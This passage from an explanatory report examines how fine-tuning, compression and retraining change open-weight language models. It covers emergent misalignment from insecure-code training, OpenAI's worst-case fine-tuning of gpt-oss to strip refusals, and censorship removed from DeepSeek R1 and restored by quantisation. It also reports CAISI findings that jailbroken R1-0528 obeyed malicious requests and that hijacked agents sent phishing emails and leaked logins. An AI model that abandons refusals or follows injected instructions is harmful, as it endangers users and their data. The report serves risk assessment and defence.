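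Stopping training earlier sometimes prevents misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, saved copies of open models during training on insecure code and looked for the last copy before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, that copy had already learned at least 90% of the task. This never worked for training on reckless medical advice, because misalignment appeared too early. OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not give them intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they instead reduced the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

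Cleaning the training data is difficult. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) cites an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which removing the most suspect training documents did no better than removing random ones for six of seven behaviours. A contractor also can't rely on a leading model to judge whether a dataset is dangerous. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict which kinds of misbehaviour a dataset would increase. On a balanced test where guessing scores 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0%. A purpose-built forecaster scored 69.7%, which is good enough to prompt a closer look but not to replace testing after training.

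The original developer may not be able to prevent the problem either. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), changes to the original training data made some models better behaved, but all four models became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets.

### Low rates and artificial data

The headline figures for misalignment depend heavily on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the original researchers chose their eight questions because the answers were interesting. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on those eight questions but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their training runs.

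But insecure code is a fairly weak cause. When the same researchers trained models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned on their main test, though that test overlaps with medical safety. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 27% to 35% on 168 unrelated prompts after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, so the effect is hard to dismiss as a product of eight well-chosen questions. Still, a question about ruling the world is more likely to draw a villainous answer than one about a missing payment, and Betley and colleagues caution that their tests may not predict harm in practice.

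Newer models give mixed evidence. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They express each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}} .$$

A rise from 10% to 28%, for example, gives 0.2. The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, but the two most recent models had much lower averages, with 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The Qwen result may reflect the model's unusual design, since the LoRA add-on reached fewer of its parts than in the other models. Unlike Schreiber and Goldstein, they found no clear relationship with model size. There is less evidence on the leading closed models, because outsiders can seldom fine-tune them. In June 2026, *Self-Modeling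 Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* described GPT-4.1 as the largest frontier model that OpenAI's public service could fine-tune.

The more serious objection is that models wrote most of the harmful training data. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Vetter and colleagues found that training on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but it did appear when they had a model turn the same material into questions and answers. The form of the data, or the style in which models write, evidently matters as well as the subject.

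Real datasets also contain mostly good examples. In the OpenAI experiments, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. But the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5% bad data, when the ordinary tests still showed no misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found misaligned answers at 5% insecure code when they used the Python prompt.

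### What a test of the tuned task misses

Suppose the contractor holds back 200 of the benefits enquiries from training, runs the fine-tuned assistant on them and finds every answer satisfactory. The contractor now knows a good deal about how the assistant handles benefits enquiries, but almost nothing about how it handles other subjects. Betley and colleagues needed separate tests for the same reason. Their 100 coding prompts could show only whether a model had learned its task, so they used 1,000 answers to each unrelated question to see whether it had become misaligned.

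Adding the standard eight questions helps, but they can miss problems too. In the models that Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code, the average misalignment rate on those questions was 0.00, but discrimination rose by an average of 0.18 on their scale. The rise in discrimination matters more to an agency that decides who receives money. Its contractor would need to test for several kinds of harm, on subjects inside and outside the training data, with the system prompt and documents in place.

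The number of answers matters as well. If a behaviour appears independently in a share $p$ of answers, the chance that $n$ answers contain no example of it is

$$(1-p)^n .$$

If a behaviour appears in 1 of 500 answers, a 200-answer test has about a 67% chance ($0.998^{200}$) of missing it. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs about 1,500 answers. This follows from $(1-p)^n \le 0.05$, or roughly $n = 3/p$, where $p$ is the fraction of answers that show the behaviour and $n$ is the number of answers tested.

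| How often the behaviour appears | Chance that 200 answers miss it | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 2% | about 150 |
| 0.41%, the rate left after repair with the Python prompt | 44% | about 730 |
| 1 in 500 | 67% | about 1,500 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 96% | about 15,000 |

At 40,000 questions a month, a fault that affects 1 in 500 answers produces 80 bad answers a month. Even if 200 test answers are all clean, the fault rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 600 bad answers a month. These figures assume that the test questions resemble the real ones and that the judge recognises every bad answer. If the judge misses half of them, the tester needs twice as many answers for the same assurance.

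The calculation does not hold if the fault depends on a trigger. Suppose 1% of claimants' messages contain a phrase that makes the assistant misbehave one time in five. The overall rate is again 1 in 500, but a tester who never uses the phrase will not see the fault even after a million answers. A tester who knew the phrase would need only 14 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it. This is a good reason to build test questions from the training data, using its wording, layout and unusual features.

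### An agency's past decisions as training data

This research found no case of emergent misalignment in a government system. Schreiber and Goldstein mention a hypothetical defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to refuse less and ends up with one that deceives its users.

The risk to an agency is therefore an inference. Emergent misalignment is much less likely than an ordinary failure in which the assistant learns mistakes from its training data. Suppose that for several years the benefits agency wrongly told people with irregular earnings that they did not qualify, and that many of the contractor's 5,000 past replies repeat the mistake. The assistant will probably learn to repeat it too, and a test that used the agency's old decisions as the correct answers would count each repetition as a success.

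It is much less certain that the damage would spread to other subjects. In experiments, training on wrong legal, financial and health advice has caused emergent misalignment, and the OpenAI team found subtle errors slightly more harmful than obvious ones. But officials wrote the agency's replies, most of which are presumably correct, and an honest mistake does not imply malice in the way insecure code does. The risk would be greater if the contractor had a model rewrite old case files as neat questions and answers, because Vetter and colleagues saw harmless-seeming training on web text cause problems when the text was in that form. Correcting the decisions before training on them would address the ordinary failure and reduce the speculative risk of spread, but someone at the agency would have to know which decisions were wrong.

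## A developer's own fine-tuning tests before releasing an open model

Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer can fine-tune it and measure the result, though it cannot watch what people do to the model afterward. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. It tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could, reasoning that if its own best attempt did not create a serious threat, other people's attempts probably wouldn't either. This test is the strongest evidence that a developer can check some downstream changes in advance.

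### What OpenAI tried

Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the models refused harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that these refusal rates describe the model as released, which a determined attacker will change. The OpenAI researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain an existing model extensively but could not build one like gpt-oss from scratch. To imitate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own training methods, which are probably better than those most attackers have.

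OpenAI's researchers produced one version of gpt-oss that almost never refused requests, one with further training in biology and access to a web browser, and one with further training in hacking exercises. Under its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also tracks a model's ability to improve AI systems, but the researchers did not test this because they judged gpt-oss too far from being dangerous in that area. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology under the framework if it would give novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.

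The researchers judged whether the altered model was dangerous in absolute terms by comparing it with human experts and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. They also compared it with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to judge whether it added to what anyone could already download.

### Biology improved and hacking hardly did

One biology test required long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

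The fine-tuned model did worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It stayed below the experts on this task even though the researchers had created training data to address the weakness. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On further tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

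Extra training made little difference to hacking ability. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and on simulated computer networks every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly through ordinary mistakes, such as misjudging how long a program would take to run or abandoning a promising approach.

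The comparison with open models was uneven, because the researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss and not its rivals. Fine-tuning would presumably have raised the rivals' scores too, so gpt-oss probably added less to the existing risk than the figures suggest. That is no help in judging the absolute risk, where the difficulty is whether OpenAI really found the worst case. Let $A$ be all the modifications an attacker could afford, $T$ the few that OpenAI tried, and $S(m)$ the model's true score after modification $m$. Then

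$$\max_{m \in T} S(m) \;\le\; \max_{m \in A} S(m).$$

Apart from measurement error, the best score OpenAI found can be lower than the true worst case but not higher. Wallace and colleagues give several reasons it might be lower, including small training sets and simple tools.

### The outside review and the decision to release

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method. OpenAI sent it an early draft with results from another model, o4-mini, before running the gpt-oss experiments, so that METR's criticism could still change those experiments. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI then corrected a laboratory-procedure test that had overstated performance, reran every model on it, and added the training data on procedural errors. OpenAI counts nine recommendations as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight.

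METR's review was narrow. It did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also did not consider an attacker with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a biology start-up that heavily retrained the model for legitimate reasons and then published the new version. METR could recommend only what OpenAI could do in 14 business days, and its nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval of the published text.

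METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI would not disclose its threshold for High or the reasoning behind it, though OpenAI said it had set thresholds internally in advance. This is a serious gap because the reassurance about gpt-oss depends on o3's rating. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except the one on laboratory procedures. It also fell short of experts on a newer troubleshooting test. The case for calling both models safe enough therefore relied heavily on their weakness at practical laboratory problems and on a threshold that no outsider could examine.

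According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to the fine-tuned model without extra training. OpenAI went ahead with the release.

OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss after releasing it, because it had no way to recall the copies people had downloaded. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast gpt-oss with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. By the time they wrote, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month.

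### Open releases since gpt-oss

Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model, other than OpenAI's, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such tests necessary in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, first to vetted security partners, then more widely through its own service, and finally as downloadable weights. A staged release lets a developer observe real use while it can still change its plans.

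Other developers have relied on comparisons with models already available. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that Meta's programming model performed no better in biology and chemistry than similar open models, including gpt-oss-120b, and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new American open model with 12 others, including gpt-oss-120b. Beam scored 61% on a test of laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, the highest of the 13 models, compared with a reference score of 31% for human experts. Four other models scored within a point of Beam. Reflection rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", which in its framework means no material increase over comparable open models. It also ran a trial with 20 people to test whether Beam helped novices more than Kimi K3 did, but the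 trial was too small to show whether it did.

This approach is weak because each release raises the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each add two points to the best open score, the score rises by twenty points, even though no single developer added much. Wallace and colleagues warned of this in 2025 and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

The absolute risk has changed. In 2025, OpenAI rated even its best released models well below "High" in cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach its "Critical" level. With the right tools, such a model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to twelve months. If that gap holds, developers will have to decide in 2027 whether to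 publish the weights of models with similar abilities, and a comparison with o3 will not help them decide.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data without text about hazardous biology. A program searched each document for listed terms, and a classifier then examined the documents that contained at least two. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the search had flagged, about 8% of the main training data. The filtered models did no worse than the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

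The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand. A government contractor is more likely to fine-tune a model on harmless text. When the researchers did this with ordinary encyclopedia text, the safeguards added after training quickly failed, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not rise.

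Filtered models could still answer well when given a passage that contained the answer, so a document library or search tool can supply what the training data left out. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, stopped models from using such passages. But nothing the researchers tested withstood further training combined with supplied passages. They add that if a search tool can find a passage, a person could find it too, so the model might give little extra help.

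A requirement of 10,000 steps would not deter a serious attacker either. The longest attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost a tiny fraction of the million dollars or more that OpenAI assumed its hypothetical attacker could spend. The study also used test questions to measure knowledge and did not measure the ability to carry out laboratory work.

OpenAI's results with filtering were less encouraging. It had filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. Yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose training data OpenAI had not cut back in the same way. Halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing a subject, which may explain the difference. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of filtering matter and that it seems to work better for whole fields of science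 than for tendencies such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. Filtering would therefore be a poor remedy for the loss of refusals that ordinary fine-tuning causes.

### How cheaply others can improve a released model

Any test before release uses the techniques available at the time, and people can apply later ones to the same weights. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a way to measure such improvements. Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of computing $C$, and somebody then improves it with a new tool or a better prompt. Let $C'$ be the amount of computing needed to train a model that does equally well without the improvement. The compute-equivalent gain is

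$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

For example, researchers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much computing to train. The fine-tuning therefore improved the model's results on those tests by as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

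| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain on selected tests | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of each answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | more than 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | more than 13 | about 0.01% | unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | more than 9 | none | about 10 times |
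| Writing 100 solutions and picking the best with a trained checker | more than 26 | about 0.05% | about 200 times |

Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million. Improving a model for 0.1% of that would cost $50,000, and for 0.01%, $5,000, so many more people can afford to improve a leading model than to train one. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers apply protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous, which leaves a "safety buffer" for later improvements.

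These figures describe past gains, and multiplying them by the abilities of a 2026 model would be a mistake. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, most of the gains were specific to certain tasks, and developers have since built many of the techniques into their models before release. When OpenAI tried several additional techniques to improve gpt-oss's hacking skills, none added more than four percentage points. In biology, though, the two main causes of improvement were browsing and the removal of refusals. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate software, such as a system that divides work among several copies of a model, might have raised the scores further.

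### Harms that a worst-case test does not cover

When a danger grows with the model's ability, a developer can use a worst-case test to check thousands of modifications that it will never see. If OpenAI's best effort left gpt-oss below expert level at laboratory troubleshooting, a contractor who trains it on benefits enquiries is very unlikely to take it above that level by accident.

Wrong decisions about benefits are different, because a model needs no special ability to make them. Suppose the contractor downloads gpt-oss-120b, trains it on the 5,000 past enquiries and sets it to recommend which claims to reject. The worst case is obvious without an experiment, since anyone could train a model to reject every claim. The agency has to test the deployed system to learn how often this version is wrong and for which claimants.

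The contractor may also change the model in ways that fine-tuning tests do not cover, such as compressing gpt-oss to run it on a cheaper machine. Casper and colleagues note that research on altered models has concentrated on fine-tuning, although compressing a model or merging it with another can also weaken its safety.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers test again after any material change to a model's training data, tools or form of release. But OpenAI would not know when the contractor had made such a change, so the contractor and the agency would be responsible for retesting.

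## Open models retrained by companies and militaries

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Within three months, two American companies had retrained it to remove Chinese state censorship. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, called its version R1 1776, and Microsoft called its own MAI-DS-R1. Both companies removed nearly all the censorship they tested for, but their models responded differently to harmful requests. The censorship also returned when Perplexity compressed its model to run it more cheaply.

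Developers have also retrained open models for military use. Researchers linked to the Chinese army adapted Meta's Llama in violation of Meta's terms, and the American company Scale AI adapted it for US forces with Meta's permission. Outsiders know much less about how those two models behave.

### Censorship in R1's weights

In DeepSeek's own app, filters interrupt or overwrite R1's answers on politically sensitive subjects. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes these filters from the behaviour that DeepSeek trained into the weights. Downloading R1 removes the filters but not the trained behaviour.

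Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, measured the censorship built into the weights of DeepSeek-R1. They collected questions on sensitive Chinese topics from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and dropped any that one of three other models flagged as harmful. From the remainder, they kept the 10,030 questions that R1 censored. Only 2.7% of the censored responses were refusals, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship. In the other responses, R1 skipped the step-by-step reasoning it normally writes before an answer and gave a stock statement favourable to China, for example that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times.

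The results also depended on the language and the task. When the researchers translated the same questions, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. When they asked it to summarise or translate articles on the same subjects, they found no censorship. An agency that tested R1 as a translator could therefore approve it and discover the censorship only when staff began asking it questions.

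### Retraining by Perplexity and Microsoft

Perplexity began with a list of about 300 topics that China censors. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, the company used a classifier to pick out 40,000 prompts on those topics, prepared factual answers with reasoning in R1's style, and fine-tuned R1 on the pairs. It then tested the new version on 1,000 other sensitive prompts. The original R1 had censored about 85% of such prompts, and the new version censored none. Scores on four general tests changed little, with the largest change in competition mathematics, from 81.0% to 79.8%.

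Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the model's page on Hugging Face, describes tests of censorship and of reasoning. It reports no test of harmful requests.

Microsoft used more data and also tried to make the model safer. *Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes about 350,000 training examples on blocked topics in several languages, with answers drafted by R1 and by Microsoft's own models. Microsoft added 110,000 safety examples from Tulu 3, a public training collection, and then compared all three models.

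| Microsoft's test | DeepSeek R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share answered of 3,300 prompts on blocked topics, in 11 languages | about 45% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Rate of harmful output on 320 requests | at least twice that of MAI-DS-R1 | at least twice that of MAI-DS-R1 | lowest of the three |
| General ability | the baseline | slightly lower, with a large drop in Chinese-language maths | about equal to R1 |

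The 45% figure follows from Microsoft's statement that its model answered 2.2 times as many of the prompts as R1 did. A buyer who compared the two retrained models only on blocked topics would have seen a difference of 0.2 percentage points and might have chosen either, even though one was at least twice as bad as the other on harmful requests. The 110,000 safety examples are the most likely reason for that gap, but Microsoft did not report training a version without them, which would have confirmed this or ruled it out.

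The harm test covers a broad range of requests, including some for copyrighted text. In one published example, R1 and R1 1776 both produced lyrics for the song "Piano Man", and MAI-DS-R1 declined because of copyright. Refusing song lyrics is a smaller gain than refusing to help with a weapon, but Hassan and colleagues report improvements in nearly all categories. In another example, MAI-DS-R1 declined to explain how to steal three kinds of car, but then named vulnerable cars and mentioned the screwdrivers and USB cables that thieves use on them.

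Microsoft ran these tests on its own product and a competitor's, so they are weaker evidence than an independent comparison. Its published tests also did not include harmless requests that sound dangerous. Adding 110,000 safety examples could easily have made the model refuse more of these requests, as safety training did in Bianchi and colleagues' experiments with LLaMA.

A check on general ability can find losses only in the areas it tests. Perplexity's four general tests of R1 1776 were in English. Microsoft's Hugging Face page for *MAI-DS-R1* reports a "significant regression" for R1 1776 on a test of school maths problems in Chinese.

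Microsoft's guidance on the same page would probably rule out the benefits assistant. Although Microsoft had improved the model considerably, it says MAI-DS-R1 is unsuitable for legal advice, including interpreting laws, and for decisions that affect people's finances or personal well-being. Many agencies would want to use the model for this kind of work. Microsoft also warns that the model still has R1's limitations, including its security weaknesses.

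Few people seem to have chosen the safer version, Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1. In the autumn of 2025, Hugging Face showed 284 downloads of it in a month, compared with 57,030 of R1 1776. Download counts are a rough guide, since one copy can serve thousands of people, but other evidence also suggests low use. OpenRouter is a service that connects customers to hosted models, and its listing *MAI DS R1* showed that no provider there had offered Microsoft's version since December 12, 2025.

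### Censorship that came back

Perplexity also released a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested this model as released, with each weight stored in 16 bits, and again with each weight stored in 8 bits. This common form of compression, called quantisation, halves the memory needed for the weights from about 140 to 70 gigabytes. The researchers used a program that finds topics a model refuses to discuss and uses each one to search for others, so they were not limited to a fixed list of questions.

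The compressed model refused questions on ten groups of politically sensitive topics that the uncompressed model did not refuse. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the compressed model skipped its reasoning and declined, as the original R1 does, while the uncompressed model described the protests.

Rager and colleagues saw similar censorship on Perplexity's live service. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the service ran the compressed model, although the company had evaluated the uncompressed one during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

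Rounding may explain why the censorship returned. Suppose a weight was 0.500 in the original model and retraining moved it to 0.503. If compression rounds weights to the nearest 0.01, both become 0.50 and the change disappears. Real compression is more elaborate, and the researchers did not establish the cause. An engineer who compresses a model to save money may not know that doing so could undo someone else's retraining.

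Naseh and colleagues also used Perplexity's service, and R1 1776 censored none of their 10,030 questions. They were interested in the full-size model, and Perplexity's fix may have come before their test, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Both results show that a customer could learn little about the system from the name "R1 1776".

The language of the question may also matter. In March 2025 the China Media Project, a non-profit research group, asked R1 1776 in Chinese about Taiwanese identity, and the model repeated the Chinese government's line almost as if it had not been retrained. The group calls this research preliminary. It also ran the test before Perplexity's fix, so if it used the live service, compression could have caused the result. Microsoft's tests in 11 languages suggest that R1 1776 would answer in most of them, but an answer can still follow the official line.

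That kind of slant is harder to remove than a refusal. The China Media Project found that on permitted subjects such as natural disasters, R1 treats government figures as infallible and describes the official response as effective and humane. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, suggest that state-censored training text is one source, because a model that has seen fewer prohibited views may be less likely to express them. Training on 40,000 questions about forbidden topics would do little to add opinions missing from the original training text.

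Uncensored answers can still be wrong. Naseh and colleagues compared R1 1776's answers to 600 of their questions with those the original R1 gave when induced to reason first. Two AI judges rated the original's answers as more factually accurate, GPT-4.1 in 58% of cases and o3 in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen and a co-author of the pro-democracy manifesto Charter 08, and GPT-4.1 judged both statements false. The comparison does not give an error rate for either model, and AI judges also make mistakes about Chinese history. Perplexity had advertised the model as unbiased, accurate and factual, but the company's main test measured whether the model avoided the question.

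Retraining can add censorship as well as remove it. According to the China Media Project, the Indian company Ola appeared to have adapted R1 so that it discussed sensitive Chinese subjects but declined to criticise the government of Narendra Modi. Another Indian company ran R1 unchanged on its own servers and advertised it as India's first "sovereign" AI. Its answers implied that parts of the disputed Himalayan border region were Chinese. Keeping the model on Indian servers protected users' data, as advertised, but did not change its answers.

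Developers often build on DeepSeek's models through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. The evidence is mixed on whether the smaller model inherits the larger one's censorship. DeepSeek's own six distilled versions of R1 censored at most 0.3% of Naseh and colleagues' questions, yet Rager and colleagues found many political refusals in the largest of the six. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, July 2026) reported that the American company CTGT had distilled a model from the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash without passing on its censorship. CTGT tested a single pair of models on 152 pairs of prompts.

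A small number of censored training examples can make a model censor a topic. Naseh and colleagues deliberately added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the mixture. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and to some questions on other Chinese topics, with no clear loss of ability in maths or science. So whether a distilled model is censored depends on which of the larger model's answers its developer happened to collect. A contractor who distilled a Chinese model on benefits enquiries would probably collect few censored answers, but would still have to check.

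### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested three DeepSeek models, including R1 and its update, R1-0528, against four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published that September, reports large differences in security.

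When CAISI used a common technique for getting round refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also gave the models tools and hid malicious instructions in the material they worked on. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on the leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' login details. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. For an agency that connects an assistant to case files and email, vulnerability to hijacking is a more serious weakness than censorship.

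The evaluation also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The announcement had an obvious political purpose, which is a reason to look for confirmation of the findings. It quotes the US commerce secretary declaring that "American AI dominates", and it followed an order to evaluate "adversary" AI. Some confirmation comes from Microsoft, which was selling access to the model. Its page for cloud customers, *DeepSeek R1 0528*, warns that R1 is less aligned than other models and recommends adding a content filter.

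NIST's later *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) again found a large difference between languages. When this model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was questioned in Chinese, its answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points, compared with 7% in English. R1-0528 scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese. The published findings of NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) covered only capability and cost.

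These tests covered DeepSeek's own releases, not R1 1776 or MAI-DS-R1, so an agency considering either retrained version could not tell from them whether the 94% still applied. Perplexity's training targeted political questions, so there is no reason to expect it made R1 harder to hijack. Microsoft's safety examples might have helped against malicious requests, but Microsoft warned that security problems remained.

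### ChatBIT and the limits of Meta's licence

Perplexity and Microsoft had DeepSeek's permission to change R1 and publish the result, but the Chinese researchers who built ChatBIT adapted Meta's Llama without permission. Reuters reported in November 2024 that they had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama for military dialogue and question answering. Six people from three institutions had described the work in a paper that June. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army.

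The paper claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. According to Reuters, the researchers did not explain how they measured this or say whether the army was using the system. Its usefulness in war is therefore unverified, and no outside group has published a test of how the training affected its refusals or accuracy.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, played the project down, telling Reuters that ChatBIT's 100,000 military dialogue records were tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. That is a good reason to doubt that the training added much knowledge, but a small dataset can still change a model's behaviour substantially. Perplexity removed nearly all of R1's measured refusals with 40,000 prompts, and Betley and colleagues produced broad misalignment in GPT-4o with 6,000 examples.

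Meta's terms banned the use of Llama for military purposes, warfare and espionage, and the company said that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. However, it could do little to enforce the ban. The researchers were running their own copy, so Meta could not cut off their access. The licence lets Meta end a user's rights after a breach and require them to delete the model, but Meta would first have to learn of the breach and then persuade a court with jurisdiction over a Chinese military institute to act.

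Outsiders learned of ChatBIT because its makers published a paper. A team that kept quiet would probably have gone unnoticed because, as Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes, no central source of data fully shows where people use open models. Before releasing Llama, Meta could have run a worst-case test, such as OpenAI's for gpt-oss, to estimate how much military skill fine-tuning might add, but the test could not have shown who would do the fine-tuning.

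Chinese military developers have since gained access to strong domestic models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen Chinese military procurement notices from that year mentioned DeepSeek. Even a perfectly enforced ban on Llama would now do little to keep the Chinese military from getting capable models.

### Defense Llama

Three days after the report on ChatBIT, Meta announced an exception to the same ban, allowing US agencies working on defence and national security, and their contractors, to use Llama. Meta soon extended the exception to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in September 2025 to further allies in Europe and Asia and to the institutions of NATO and the European Union. These changes affected only who was allowed to use the weights for military work, and the weights themselves stayed the same for everyone.

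Scale AI, which prepares training data and builds AI systems for government, announced Defense Llama on the day Meta made its first exception. Scale had fine-tuned Llama 3 on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Defense Department policy. It offered the model to US national security users on controlled government networks, for work such as planning operations and analysing intelligence. Scale said the training aligned the model with the department's rules on armed conflict and its ethical principles for AI. The announcement included no test results to support this.

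The public could see one advertised answer, in an image on Scale's website. A user asked which guided bombs an F-35B fighter could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while limiting damage to the surroundings, and the reply listed several. The Intercept showed the image to weapons and targeting specialists later that month, and they criticized it harshly. One called the answer worthless. They also objected to the question, because militaries choose a weapon only after studying the target, including how the building is constructed and who or what is nearby. A fluent list of bombs that skips those steps could give an inexperienced officer false confidence.

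Scale replied that the image was a hypothetical example for a website, and called it ridiculous to suggest that the example represented what the deployed model would produce. If Scale is right, the specialists' criticism applies to its advertising, and the quality of Defense Llama remains unknown. The one answer the public had seen would also be no evidence that the training had worked.

*Hawkish AI?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that national security organisations test models continuously, fine-tune them on data chosen by experts, and use realistic scenarios as tests. Scale says it has done the fine-tuning. Its military customers may have done the recommended testing in private, and some secrecy is reasonable because publishing an army's test questions could help its enemies. Publishing how often a model makes false statements about the law of war, before and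 after fine-tuning, would reveal much less.

Meta may not know the answer either. In June 2025 it bought 49% of Scale, the company that had modified its model, but owning shares does not let Meta's engineers read conversations on a classified network.

### Training on classified data

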